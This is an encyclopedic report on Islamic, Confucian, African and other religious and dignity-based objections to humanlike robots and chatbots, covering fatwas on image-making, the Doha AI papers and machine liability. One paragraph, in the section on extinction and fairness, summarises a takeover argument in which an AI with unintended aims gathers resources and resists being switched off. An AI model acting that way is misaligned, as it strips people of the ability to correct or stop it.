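# Religious and dignity-based objections to humanlike machines outside the West

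## What is being objected to, and on what grounds

A humanlike machine is a robot or program that imitates human form, voice, conversation or judgement. Examples include a two-legged robot with a face, a phone assistant with a friendly voice, a chatbot that counsels people as a priest would, and a program that decides on loans as a bank officer would. Most public argument about such machines concerns what might go wrong, but some religious and moral thinkers hold that certain of them should not exist, or should not do certain work, even if nothing goes wrong. Muslim jurists, Hindu and Buddhist teachers, Confucian philosophers, African and Indigenous thinkers and Orthodox Christian theologians have all raised such objections, and others within the same traditions have answered them.

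Humanlike machines have a long history. *Religion among Robots* (Geraci, 2024) describes Egyptian temple statues that priests may have moved or spoken through from inside, steam- and water-driven figures in ancient Greece, and clockwork figures that still run in European cathedrals. Humanoid robots are still rare, but their numbers are growing. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 worldwide in 2025, according to *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026), while factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Other counts for the same period, in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Religious groups built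 chatbots on the technology behind ChatGPT soon after it appeared in late 2022, and *Religion among Robots* also mentions robots that chant mantras, wave camphor flames or offer blessings.

### Four things a person may object to

Some people object to making a human likeness, whether a face or a body, regardless of what goes on inside it. A shopkeeper might order stock through a chatbot every morning but refuse a robot greeter because it has eyes, lips and hands, even though he would accept a plain kiosk running the same software. This kind of objection is ancient. Ni (2014) notes in *Seek and You Will Find It* that Confucius condemned the custom of burying figurines with the dead because the figurines were images of human beings.

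A person can accept likenesses and still object to a machine that simulates a mind, because it makes someone seem present when nobody is. A widow might keep her husband's photograph on the wall and play old recordings of his voice, yet refuse her son's offer of a program that has learned from her husband's letters and would answer her in his voice. The same objection can apply to sacred presence, as when a worshipper who bows every day before a carved image of a god recoils from a chatbot that answers prayers in the god's name.

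Treating a machine as an accountable person raises a separate objection, because someone can enjoy a machine's imitation of conversation and still deny that it can make a promise or bear blame. Suppose a patient likes her hospital's chatty booking assistant, which has a human name and makes small jokes. It cancels her scan by mistake, and the hospital writes to tell her that the assistant has taken responsibility. She is angry because she wants a human being to answer for the error. The Southern Baptist Convention, a Protestant body in the United States, took a similar position in 2019. Geraci reports that the Convention denied that any technology could or should have "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency".

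The last case concerns handing human duties over to machines. A man lets a robot with arms and a pleasant voice lift his sick father out of bed, but he will not let it sit with his father through the final night. He would also refuse a machine that did not look or talk like a person, because he objects to giving up his own duty to sit with his father.

These differences matter because a change that meets one objection may not meet another. Removing the face from a care robot would satisfy the shopkeeper but not the son. A law requiring a named human to answer for every machine error would help the patient, but the widow would still not want the program. Real machines also tend to raise all four objections at once. A robot that has a monk's face, speaks as a holy figure, gives moral guidance and replaces the person who used to give it could offend on every count, so two people who both call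 it wrong may object to different things.

### Wrong in itself, or wrong because of harm

People also give different kinds of reasons. An act-based objection is that making or using the machine is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences, while an outcome-based objection is that it causes or risks harm. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the objector would still object if the harm were removed.

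Metz (2023), in *Vitality, Community, and Human Dignity in Africa*, gives a medical example in which researchers monitor people's intimate behaviour without telling them. One explanation is that this is wrong because people who discover it feel violated, lose trust, and become less willing to deal with others. Metz observes that, on this explanation, the researchers' real failing was that they did not keep their secret, and nothing would have gone wrong if nobody had ever found out. He concludes that a fuller explanation must include the nature of the behaviour itself, since one cannot genuinely share a life with people who do not know the basic terms of the dealings.

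The example also applies to a companion program that lets a lonely man believe a woman is writing to him. An outcome-based objector has to show that he becomes dependent, loses money, or suffers when he learns the truth, while an act-based objector can call the arrangement wrong on the first day, when he is still happy. A careful trial in which such users grew less lonely would therefore weaken the outcome-based objection but not the act-based one. This makes act-based objections hard to refute with evidence, but they are also hard to pass on, because a listener who does not share the underlying belief about God, duty or friendship has no obvious reason to accept them.

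Many people object both that using such a machine does harm and that it is wrong in itself, and the two objections can be hard to separate. Suppose a son has a machine sit with his dying father. If this makes him a colder man, it harms him rather than his father. But if leaving a dying parent to a machine is itself a failure as a son, it is wrong even if no harm follows. Traditions that care a great deal about the formation of character often make both objections.

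### Three senses of dignity

Dignity is a worth that others must respect. The idea that everyone has it equally is fairly recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word mostly meant rank or merit until about 1830–1850, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined it that way. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to the inherent dignity of all members of the human family. Objections to humanlike machines draw on three accounts of how a person comes to have this worth.

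In the account most familiar from human rights law, everyone is born with equal dignity and doesn't have to earn it. Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant usually trace this dignity to reason and freedom, and many Christians trace it to creation in the image of God. Ni raises two difficulties. The first is that if dignity depends on an attribute such as reason, newborn babies and people in comas may lack it, but if it depends on no attribute, nothing explains why human beings have it and other things do not. The second is that it is unclear why dignity needs protection if nobody can take it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's answer to the second difficulty. Just as a person can be legally free while in chains, "dignity" can mean both a standing that everyone has and the demand that others honour it.

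Waldron's answer leaves open which attribute confers dignity, and the choice affects whether a machine could have it. If reason confers dignity, a machine that truly reasoned would have some claim to it. The philosopher Remy Debes accepts the general point. He argues that human beings should not give up a sound account of their dignity merely because whales or Martians proved to be rational too. If creation in God's image confers dignity, a machine gets no closer to having it by imitating humans, however well, unless that image consists in reason.

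Dignity may instead be something people earn through self-cultivation, not a right they are born with, a view Ni finds in the Confucian classics. On this view, a machine can do damage without insulting anybody. Someone who has a program write every letter of condolence loses the practice through which people learn to mourn with others. The view also seems to rank people, and Confucian philosophers disagree about it. *Virtue, Dignity, and Constitutional Democracy* (2022) describes a "meritocratic" camp that treats dignity as the result of long moral effort and an "egalitarian" camp that, following the ancient thinker Mencius, bases it on a potential for goodness that everyone shares. The chapter defends the egalitarian position, partly because earned dignity gives weak support to citizens' rights and to independent courts.

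People may also hold dignity through relationships. Metz builds one such account from ideas common in African thought. He proposes that human beings are special because of their capacity for relationships in which people share a way of life and care about how one another's lives go, which is roughly what English speakers call friendship or love. Other versions rest on ties that already exist, above all with ancestors and with God. If dignity rests on a capacity, people may have it from birth, because a capacity can belong to them by nature. The other versions require the ties to actually exist. Both kinds of account raise the question of whether a companion robot can belong to a "we". If it cannot care about anyone for that person's own sake, then it is not a friend, even if a user gives it a friend's place and the conversation is good.

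Dignity has so many meanings that some philosophers would rather drop the word. In a widely read 2003 editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote that dignity "is a useless concept" and means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy, their power to decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that she gave little argument for this, but her criticism has some force against vague claims about robots. A critic who says that a robot nurse offends the dignity of old people may just find the robot distasteful, or may mean only that nobody asked the old people whether they wanted it, in which case "consent" would be the clearer word.

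*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues against equating respect for dignity with respect for autonomy. If the two were the same, neither slavery that a person freely entered nor dire poverty would in itself violate dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. The paper grants that adding a list of basic rights to autonomy could satisfy liberals and most jurists, but not those who think respect for a person goes further than respect for rights.

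This seems enough to show that the word "dignity" can add something of its own to an objection, though not that any particular use of it succeeds. Suppose the sick father, thinking clearly and under no pressure, asks for the robot to keep him company on his last night. His autonomy is intact, so a son who still thinks the arrangement is beneath human dignity has to explain which kind of dignity he means, whose it is, and what the robot does to it.

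### Extinction and fairness

Two other arguments dominate public debate about artificial intelligence. One, the extinction-risk argument, holds that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In its usual form, developers may build systems that outdo people at planning, science and persuasion, but fail to give them the aims they intended. A system with other aims would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, notes that writers often support this fear with analogies to nuclear weapons or runaway evolution. The argument is based on outcomes, and it applies even to a program with no face or voice.

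The fairness objection is that AI systems treat groups unequally, or spread benefits and burdens unjustly. A bank's program trained on past decisions may turn down reliable borrowers from a district the bank used to avoid. A voice assistant may work well in one language and badly in another. This concern has wide support. Younas draws on a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and research bodies around the world, and finds that fairness is a recurring theme, along with transparency, privacy and human dignity. People support it on different grounds, such as equal rights, social harmony or divine justice.

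### How loose a label "non-Western" is

The label "non-Western" is convenient but misleading if taken strictly. Muslims live in Birmingham, Buddhists live in California, and most Filipinos are Catholic. Eastern Orthodoxy, the main form of Christianity in Greece, Russia, Romania and several other countries, is partly European. This report covers it because its theology developed separately from that of the Catholic and Protestant churches, whose ideas shaped much of the Western debate.

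Some of these views are also held in the West, as the Southern Baptists who refused moral agency to machines show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dignity* describes an account by the Catholic theologian James Hanvey in which human dignity rests on relation to God and to other people, a view close to that of some of the African thinkers. When Metz calls a view African, he means that it recurs in Africa in a way it has tended not to elsewhere, not that all Africans hold it or that nobody else does. Cultures also change through contact with one another, as Younas stresses, so a view that is common in a place today may have come from somewhere else.

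None of these traditions has a single position. Ni warns that "Confucianism" is a loose name for several strands of thought, and he offers his own reading as "a" Confucian approach, not "the" Confucian approach. Claims about what Islam or Hinduism teaches on robots need the same caution, and should usually be attributed to a particular scholar, council or temple.

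## The Islamic objection to making likenesses of living beings

Most Islamic jurists restrict *taswir*, the making of images or forms of living creatures. The restriction long predates robots and rests on hadiths, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did. The ninth-century scholar al-Bukhari collected several about image-makers. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 5951*, Muhammad warns that people who make pictures will be punished on the Day of Resurrection and told, "Make alive what you have created," which they cannot do. In the preceding report on the website Hadith Unlocked, an early scholar named Masruq notices figures in a house and recalls Muhammad's warning that picture-makers will suffer the most severe punishment.

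Other hadiths mark out the limits of the ban. The Saudi jurist Kharif gathers many of them in *التصوير في مجسمات الروبوت* ("Image-making in robot figures"). She took up the subject after seeing a machine in the form of a complete woman greet guests at a function. In one report, a man who made pictures asks Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas for a ruling. Ibn Abbas tells him that every picture-maker will go to the Fire, but that if he must carry on, he should make trees and things without a soul. In another, the angel Gabriel stays out of Muhammad's house because of a statue at the door. He tells Muhammad to have its head cut off, so that it becomes like a tree, and to have a patterned curtain cut up for cushions. Yet in a third, Muhammad refuses to enter a room because his wife Aisha had bought a cushion with pictures on it. These reports are hard to reconcile, and jurists have disagreed about the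 details ever since.

### Rivalry with God, or a road to idols

Jurists usually explain the ban in one of two ways. Many hold that the image-maker sets himself up as a rival to God. Kharif cites a hadith in which God asks who does greater wrong than a person who tries to create as He creates, and challenges such people to create a speck, a seed or a grain of barley. Al-Bukhari also put the "make alive" command in his book on God's oneness (*Sahih al-Bukhari 7558*), under the Quranic verse "While Allah has created you and what you make!" On this account, the act of carving a human figure is wrong in itself, even if nobody ever bows to the figure.

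It is less clear why carving a tree should then be allowed, since God made trees too, and the challenge mentions a grain of barley. The usual answer is that only God breathes a soul into a body, so only someone who makes a figure of a creature with a soul pretends to do His work. Kharif adds that "make alive" makes sense only as a command about such creatures. This reading is reasonable, though the barley is still hard to reconcile with it.

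The other explanation is that images lead to idolatry. MV Republic, a Maldivian news site, reports that the country's Supreme Council for Fatwa issued a fatwa (an opinion on a question of Islamic law) against monuments that depict animals. The council argued that earlier peoples had put up objects in memory of righteous individuals and ended up worshipping them. This reason is outcome-based, because it concerns what people may do with the image.

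If the ban exists only to prevent idolatry, it may lapse once that danger has passed. Abu Sa'id al-Istakhri, a jurist who died in 940, thought it applied only during Muhammad's lifetime, when people had just given up their idols. He argued that a permanent ban would have had to cover images of everything people admire, since Arabs before Islam had also worshipped trees and stones. The reformer Muhammad Rashid Rida reasoned similarly a thousand years later. So did Taha al-Alwani, who thanked those responsible for including a figure of Muhammad in the frieze of the United States Supreme Court.

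Kharif rejects this whole line of argument. She replies that the hadiths themselves give rivalry with God's creation as the reason for the prohibition, and that the temptation to venerate images has existed since Noah's time and is still visible today. Her first reply is stronger. Many Muslim-majority countries have statues of national figures, and there is no sign of their citizens leaving Islam to worship them, which weakens her second reply. But the absence of worship hardly matters if making the likeness is itself the offence.

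### The Dar al-Mustafa fatwa

Dar al-Mustafa, a seminary in Tarim, Yemen, has applied these rules to robots in a fatwa that follows the Shafi'i school, one of the four Sunni schools of law. Weltch, who studied at the seminary for three years, sets out the fatwa in English in *Is It Permissible to Produce Robots That Don't Resemble Human Beings?*, which the website SeekersGuidance published in April 2022. The questioner asked whether one may make robots that do not resemble humans and do not have a human face.

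Weltch answers that a robot can have a human form even without a human face or skin, and that making one with all its limbs is a major sin. Weltch says this holds even if the owner wants the robot only for cleaning, because Muhammad's warnings to people who make three-dimensional forms are so severe.

Children's toys are exempt, for boys as well as girls, because Aisha played with dolls in Muhammad's presence and he did not object. Weltch explains that such toys teach children to raise children of their own. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia instead reasons that nobody worships or honours a toy, and that children tend to pull the heads off. Weltch's reason would cover few household robots, because few teach anyone to raise a child. The Mufti's Office's reason could extend to a robot that mops floors, because it is not an object of honour.

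The fatwa records a disagreement between two sixteenth-century authorities of the school over figures with missing parts. Ibn Hajar al-Haytami allowed a figure that plainly lacks something it could not live without, such as the lower half of its body. Al-Ramli did not allow even that. Neither opinion would exempt a robot for lacking a hand, since people can live without one, or for lacking a liver, since only outward resemblance counts. Weltch also mentions unnamed scholars who held that making such figures is not strictly forbidden as long as nobody worships them.

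The fatwa also allows people to keep any robot they are allowed to make. A robot that was wrong to make is also wrong to keep if its owner wants it as an ornament, as an object of reverence, or "to fulfill some physical desire". But he may keep it to clean, farm or do other menial work, and visitors may enter the house. The jurists disagreed only about whether the angels of mercy would enter too. Ibn Hajar thought they would not, while the elder al-Ramli thought they would, because Muhammad had kept two pillows with figures on them. Weltch reports that al-Ramli's view became the established one in the school.

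The two reasons for the ban help explain why the fatwa lets a family use a machine that nobody should have built. A maker rivals God by producing the figure, and that rivalry ends when the figure is finished. An owner might fall into idolatry, but people do not revere a machine they use to clean the bathroom. Most of the burden therefore falls on engineers. A Muslim household could let an imported humanoid sweep its courtyard, but a Muslim technician could not help assemble one. Buying such a robot also helps pay for the next one to be made, which is presumably why some other jurists forbid selling and owning these figures as well as making them.

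### Four designs

The Dar al-Mustafa fatwa forbids building a household humanoid with two arms, two legs and a head, even if it has a smooth visor instead of a face. A family may still keep one for housework. IslamWeb's *Origami Figures Imitating Living Beings* reports that some contemporary scholars allow a complete figure if it has no eyes, nose or mouth. IslamQA's *Drawing the shape of a person without features using the Flash software* (2022) is stricter, and forbids even drawing and animating a featureless person on a computer. IslamWeb's *Adding Facial Features to Inanimate Drawings* (2025) extends the ban to imaginary beings such as a winged horse.

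Whether a humanoid may be kept can also depend on its job. The greeter that Kharif saw did no menial work. If its owner had put it there mainly to impress the guests, it would be close to an ornament, and on that view the guests should have stayed away.

A torso with arms and a head, mounted on a wheeled base, is almost exactly the case on which Ibn Hajar and al-Ramli disagreed. A manufacturer who follows Ibn Hajar may build it if the lower body is clearly missing. Hiding the wheels under a long robe would be risky, because the machine would look like a complete person standing still. A manufacturer who follows al-Ramli must not build it at all. IslamWeb reports that most scholars accept figures that lack a part essential to life, such as the head or the chest, so a headless version would satisfy more scholars.

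A robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter raises little difficulty because it does not have the shape of any creature, and Kharif found no contemporary scholar who objects to such robots. A lifelike human arm with skin and fingernails might trouble someone who agrees with al-Ramli, since he refused to excuse a human form merely because it was incomplete.

The fatwa does not apply to an assistant that exists only as a voice, because such an assistant has no form. Some jurists, however, have begun to consider imitation in a wider sense, which they call *tashabbuh*. On this approach, a cloned voice or a fake video of a person can be a forbidden likeness, even though it casts no shadow, if it deceives people or takes over someone's identity. An assistant with an invented voice would normally be allowed, but a program that speaks to a widow in her dead husband's voice might not be, particularly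 if it led her to forget that she was talking to a machine.

### The Doha papers and Resolution 258

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy deliberates on fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. The jurists who adopted its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had 33 papers on AI to consider, written by scholars from 20 countries for the Academy's session in Doha in May 2025. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* ("A fiqh framework for artificial intelligence in Islam"; Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 33 papers.

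The reviewers sorted the 33 papers under five headings: legal capacity, responsibility, liability for damage, imitation of God's creation, and alteration of God's creation. A paper could appear under more than one heading. This was a narrative review, which summarises and compares papers without a fixed protocol, so the counts depend on the reviewers' judgement of what each paper was mainly about. One reviewer, Irwan Mohd Subri, had also written one of the papers.

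Seven papers dealt with the imitation of living beings, mostly the making of robots that look like people. All seven writers accepted that Islamic law forbids some such imitation, but they disagreed about how much.

| Position | Papers | Where the writers came from | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject robots that copy humans almost perfectly | 2 | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Such robots confuse belief and blur the line between human and machine |
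| Allow them under conditions | 2 | Guinea, Pakistan | The degree of likeness, the maker's intention and the effects decide the matter |
| Broadly allow them | 3 | Malaysia, Tunisia, Chad | Robots are tools, and they save lives, teach or help to spread the faith |

The two strict writers rely on a principle called blocking the means, under which jurists forbid something harmless in itself because it tends to lead to something forbidden. Their case therefore depends partly on outcomes. They object that copying the human form imitates God's creation, but they also predict that it will confuse people about what a human being is. Evidence could count against that prediction, though not against the charge of imitating God's creation.

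Writers who take a middle position accept a ban on complete copies of human beings but make exceptions. They rely on an old maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, and a second that treats a pressing need as a necessity. So they would allow humanoids in medicine, security and military work, under religious supervision. They do not object to robots that are plainly mechanical.

The permissive writers argue that a humanoid is unlike a statue because it is a tool without spirit or consciousness. This argument is weak as it stands, because a statue has no spirit either, and the image-maker in the hadith is condemned because he cannot supply one. Their appeal to intention is better. If the sin is to compete with God, an engineer who only wants a machine that can climb stairs may not be committing it. But this defence would be harder to make for a company that advertises its robot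 as indistinguishable from a living woman.

The permissive group also varies. The Tunisian paper allows humanoids on grounds of necessity, in medicine and critical industries, which is close to the middle group's position. Someone else could have placed it there, making three papers in the middle group and two in the permissive group instead of two and three. Either way, two papers reject humanoids and five would allow at least some.

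Only two of the 33 papers dealt with altering God's creation, a different offence that concerns changes to people who already exist, not the making of figures that resemble them. The ban goes back to hadiths against tattooing, plucking the eyebrows and filing gaps between the teeth for beauty. A Moroccan scholar applied it to genetic engineering, bioprinted organs and attempts to give people extraordinary abilities, with an exception for treatment that restores health. An Indian scholar applied it briefly to chips that companies might implant in the brain to control what people think. Neither case is a humanlike machine. Ashaari and colleagues themselves propose a wider reading, under which software that steadily reshapes how people think and see themselves could count as altering creation, even without changing the body. That reading might cover a very persuasive chatbot, but it might also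 cover a social media feed.

The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy then adopted a resolution that avoids most of these disputes. It made the development and use of AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- The AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
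- It must protect information and respect public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The council also asked for a study of whether AI could have legal personality, which belongs to the separate question of accountability.

The resolution does not mention human form, statues or *taswir*, but that does not mean it permits building humanoids. The council had seen papers on both sides and may have left the subject out because its members disagreed, or because they thought the existing rules about images were enough. A jurist who considers a humanoid an unlawful image can still say that it fails the first condition.

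The Academy's council defined AI in the resolution as programs and machines "that simulate human intelligence" and declared it permissible by default. The Academy therefore does not regard imitating human thought as in itself an offence against God. The resolution gives no support to a Muslim who objects to chatbots on the ground that only God can make a mind, but it leaves open objections to a robot's arms and legs.

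### How far Muslim authorities agree

Claims of unanimity are common in this debate, but even for statues they are only nearly right. The Maldivian council spoke of a scholarly consensus, and Kharif reports that all four Sunni schools forbid free-standing figures of creatures with souls. Yet Kharif notes in a footnote that two major Hanafi authorities, al-Sarakhsi and al-Kasani, did not use the word "forbidden". Al-Sarakhsi called such images disliked. A much later Hanafi, Ibn Abidin, explained that the school meant a dislike that amounts to prohibition. Al-Istakhri also dissented, and a count of the four Sunni schools leaves out Shia jurists.

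The apparent agreement is partly a result of Kharif's method. She states at the outset that she will leave out anomalous opinions where the founders of the four schools agree. This rule is normal in her discipline and keeps a legal study from treating every stray remark as a serious option. It also means that the absence of dissenters from such a study does not show that there were none.

Agreement about statues does not extend to robots. The Maldivian fatwa was about monuments, and its consensus concerned making and displaying idols. That consensus covers a humanoid that carries laundry only if the humanoid is the same sort of thing as a statue, and contemporary jurists disagree about whether it is. Kharif lists two positions and calls the permissive one weak and anomalous. She wrote before the Doha session, where five of the seven scholars who discussed imitation were prepared to allow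 humanoids in at least some circumstances, which makes it difficult to call the permissive view anomalous now.

The sources agree more about using robots. Farhat, in *The Usage of Robot In the scale of Islamic jurisprudence*, concludes that using robots in everyday life is generally permissible. The Dar al-Mustafa fatwa is consistent with this, since it allows the owner of even a complete humanoid to put it to work.

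The fullest case for permission in Kharif's study comes from Ahmad al-Bura'i, a jurist at al-Azhar University in Cairo. He argues that jurists exempted dolls because they are useful to girls, and that an exemption with an intelligible reason should extend to other things that share the reason. Since robots are far more useful than dolls, he concludes that they should be exempt too. Kharif answers that the exemption was for small children, not adults, that children treat dolls roughly and so do not honour them, and that a robot can be useful without looking like a living thing.

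The matter depends on the last of these answers. It is convincing for a factory, where a plain arm often does the work better. It is less convincing for a home, because stairs, door handles and cupboards suit human bodies, which engineers give as a reason for building humanoids. But that reason supports only legs and hands, so someone who fully accepted al-Bura'i's reasoning could still ask a manufacturer to justify a pretty face.

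### Moving figures in Muslim history

Muslims built humanlike machines centuries before these fatwas. Al-Jazari, an engineer at a court in what is now south-eastern Turkey, completed a book of mechanical devices in 1206. It includes a figure of a servant that pours water for washing the hands, and a boat with a band of mechanical musicians. Ahmed and La (2020) use the history of religion and robotics to argue that religious traditions have often helped technical progress. Al-Jazari's machines show that the ban on statues did not stop skilled Muslims from making moving figures. But they are poor evidence of what the law allowed, because the musicians in the boat were meant to entertain drinking parties, and Islam forbids wine.

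Some writers claimed to do what the image-maker in the hadith cannot, which is to make the figure live. A large body of alchemical texts is attributed to Jabir ibn Hayyan, who is supposed to have lived in the eighth century, though much of it is probably later work. Parts of it describe how to generate animals and even human beings artificially, using a mould in the shape of the desired creature inside a turning sphere. The recipes did not work, but they show that the ambition to make living beings had a place in Muslim intellectual life, though not that jurists approved of it.

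Better evidence comes from a jurist who built such machines himself. Shihab al-Din al-Qarafi, a leading scholar of the Maliki school who died in 1285, had heard of a candle-clock made for a sultan. A small figure came out of it every hour, and at dawn another climbed to the top and wished the sultan a happy morning. Al-Qarafi made his own version, in which a lion's eyes changed colour every hour, two birds dropped pebbles, and at daybreak the figure of a man appeared with a finger in his ear, as if giving the call to prayer. He also made an animal that walked, turned its head and whistled.

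Al-Bura'i cites this as proof that the ban covers only objects that people might worship. The Syrian scholar Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda (d. 1997) thought that a man of al-Qarafi's learning and character would never have made something forbidden. Abu Ghudda assumes what he needs to show, since learned people sometimes do what they should not. Kharif replies that no one's practice can override a clear hadith. But al-Qarafi knew the hadiths. He accepted the ban on statues, and according to a passage Kharif quotes elsewhere in her study, he allowed girls to have dolls only if the figures were too incomplete to live.

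So he must have seen some difference between a statue and his clock, unless he failed to apply his own rule. Perhaps he thought the rule against images did not cover a working mechanism, as al-Bura'i's argument requires. Or perhaps the little men lacked some vital part, in which case the ordinary rule allowed them and they are no evidence that he would have allowed complete humanoids. His description of the clock does not settle the question, because the only shortcoming he mentions is that he could not make the figure speak.

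## The Islamic objection to treating a machine as an accountable agent

Another Islamic objection is that nobody should treat a machine as someone who can have duties, give rulings or bear blame. This objection applies to a talking program whether or not it has a face. Al-Qarafi could not make his clockwork figure speak, but a phone can now speak well enough for people to ask it religious questions.

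The argument is that God will judge people for what they did, and that it would be unjust to judge a being that could not understand a command, intend an act or choose differently. Accountability therefore requires reason, intention and will, which belong only to a being with a spirit. A machine has no spirit, so it has no duties, its answer to a question of religious law is not a valid fatwa, and nobody can blame it for a mistake.

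Jurists discuss much of this under *ahliyya*, or legal capacity, which requires reason, will and moral awareness. Ashaari and colleagues, who reviewed the 33 Doha papers, distinguish the capacity to have rights and obligations from the capacity to perform acts that the law recognises. A newborn has the first without the second, so she can inherit a house but cannot sell it. A person to whom God's commands apply, normally a sane adult, is a *mukallaf*.

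The claim about spirit is the least secure part of the argument. A newborn has a spirit but is not yet accountable, so having a spirit is not enough to make a being accountable. Muslims also believe that God will judge the jinn, invisible beings He made from fire, so an accountable being need not be human. A spirit may still be necessary, but in the Quran God has Muhammad tell people who ask about it that they have received only a little knowledge (17:85). A jurist who relies on spirit, rather than on reason and will, does not have to keep checking what machines can do.

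### Honour and stewardship

In the Quran, God says that He has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them to many of His creatures (17:70). Muslims call this honour *karama*, which is also the modern Arabic word for dignity. God gives it to people because they descend from Adam, so they have it from birth. Commentators disagreed about what it consists of. Some mentioned speech or upright posture, but al-Qurtubi, writing in the thirteenth century, preferred reason, because accountability depends on it.

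If al-Qurtubi is right, calling a machine responsible credits it with reason, the quality by which God honoured human beings. A Muslim could add that even a machine that truly reasoned would not share this honour, because the verse is about Adam's descendants.

The idea of stewardship also supports the objection. God tells the angels that He is placing a *khalifa* on earth (2:30), which many modern Muslims understand as a steward who acts on God's behalf, though some early commentators took it to mean a successor to earlier inhabitants. In another verse, the heavens, the earth and the mountains decline a trust that humanity then takes on (33:72). A steward may use tools, but if a farmer lets a program decide how much water to draw from a shared well and his neighbour's crops die, the farmer still has to answer for it.

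### Eight papers on capacity

Eight of the Doha papers concentrated on capacity, and all eight writers deny that AI is a *mukallaf*. Ashaari and colleagues also say at one point that all eight deny it both kinds of legal capacity, but their summaries of the papers show less agreement than that. The Malaysian scholar Muhammad Akram Lal al-Din set out three possible statuses:

- AI has no legal capacity at all.
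- AI has a limited capacity to hold rights and obligations.
- AI may come to have the capacity to act in certain contexts.

He suggested that the law might recognise AI's actions in managing property or carrying out automated contracts, but not actions that require intention and moral awareness. Responsibility before God would stay with people, in layers, from the algorithm's developers to its owners and users. The reviewers compare this to strict liability, under which someone pays for harm without proof of fault.

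Samar al-Sa'fi of Tunisia was also somewhat open to recognising AI's functions within limits. The other six were less open, and the reviewers rate Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, as the firmest. The writers therefore agree that a machine does not answer to God, but disagree on whether the law could ever give it any status.

Ashaari and colleagues criticise many of the papers for writing about "AI" without separating narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would learn and decide across many fields as people do. They think a spam filter obviously has no moral capacity, but find it less obvious what to say about a system that seemed to be aware of itself. The criticism is fair, especially now that a single chatbot can discuss medicine, contracts and poetry. Yet they also say that even general AI would lack a spirit and so could not be a *mukallaf*. If the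 lack of a spirit settles the matter, separating narrow from general AI does not change the verdict. The distinction matters only to jurists who think reason and will might be enough.

### Who pays for the damage

All seven papers that dealt with compensation for harm place the burden on people. Scholars from the United Arab Emirates and Benin compare an AI system to a riding animal. Just as a rider pays for the damage his horse does while he controls it, the owner or operator of an AI system pays for the damage it does. The comparison is apt because a horse moves by itself and can surprise its rider, but is not held liable.

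The comparison with a ridden animal works less well when nobody is controlling the machine. A well-known hadith excuses harm done by an animal acting on its own, and jurists have usually asked whether somebody was riding it, leading it or careless in letting it loose. A delivery robot that swerves into a pedestrian while its owner is asleep looks more like a stray animal, so a strict use of the analogy might leave the pedestrian without compensation. Other papers avoid this problem by basing liability on the cause of the harm. Under this approach, the manufacturer pays if the system was defective, and the user pays for carelessness or ignorance, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program without knowing how to use it.

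A Nigerian scholar used an older distinction between the person who does a harmful act directly and the one who only causes it. He classed AI as a technical cause and the human being as the direct doer. This seems backwards when a driverless car hits a cyclist, because the owner only switched the car on. Since jurists generally hold the direct doer liable first, calling the owner the direct doer assumes the owner is liable without showing why. Ashaari and colleagues concede that autonomy blurs the distinction, and suggest asking who controlled the system, who could foresee the risk and who benefited, which gives a judge more grounds for a decision.

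### Machine-issued fatwas

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a divorce her husband pronounced in a rage is valid. Jurists have long disagreed about such cases, and the answer may depend on how angry he was and whether he knew what he was saying. If the chatbot gets it wrong, she may leave a marriage that still stands or stay in one that has ended.

Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ruled in September 2025 that Muslims may not rely on AI programs for fatwas. In Dar al-Ifta al-Misriyya's *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* ("The ruling on using AI applications to seek fatwas"), he accepts AI in principle, citing a Qur'anic verse in which God makes everything in the heavens and the earth serve humanity (45:13). He restricts its use because no program "until now" matches the flexibility of a trained human being, who can fit a fatwa to the time, the place and the person.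 He grants that some programs perform as well as experts at certain tasks, but says that giving fatwas is not one of them. This is an objection to the machine's competence, and it would no longer apply if a program handled questions as well as a good mufti does.

Abdelnour (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç* ("Artificial Intelligence and Faith"), argues that a fatwa needs a person behind it who will answer before God if the advice does harm. He accepts that a system may one day seem more knowledgeable than any individual human, and he welcomes programs that search thousands of classical texts and point scholars to forgotten debates. But he thinks people can delegate only tasks, not moral accountability.

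The Doha papers seem to leave room for a compromise in which a program drafts a fatwa and a mufti checks and signs it. Ashaari and colleagues report that a Sudanese scholar considered an AI fatwa invalid without human supervision, and that a Jordanian scholar held muftis and fatwa institutions responsible for errors, even under criminal law. Much would depend on how carefully the mufti checks, because one who signed several hundred drafts a day would take the blame for judgements he had hardly made.

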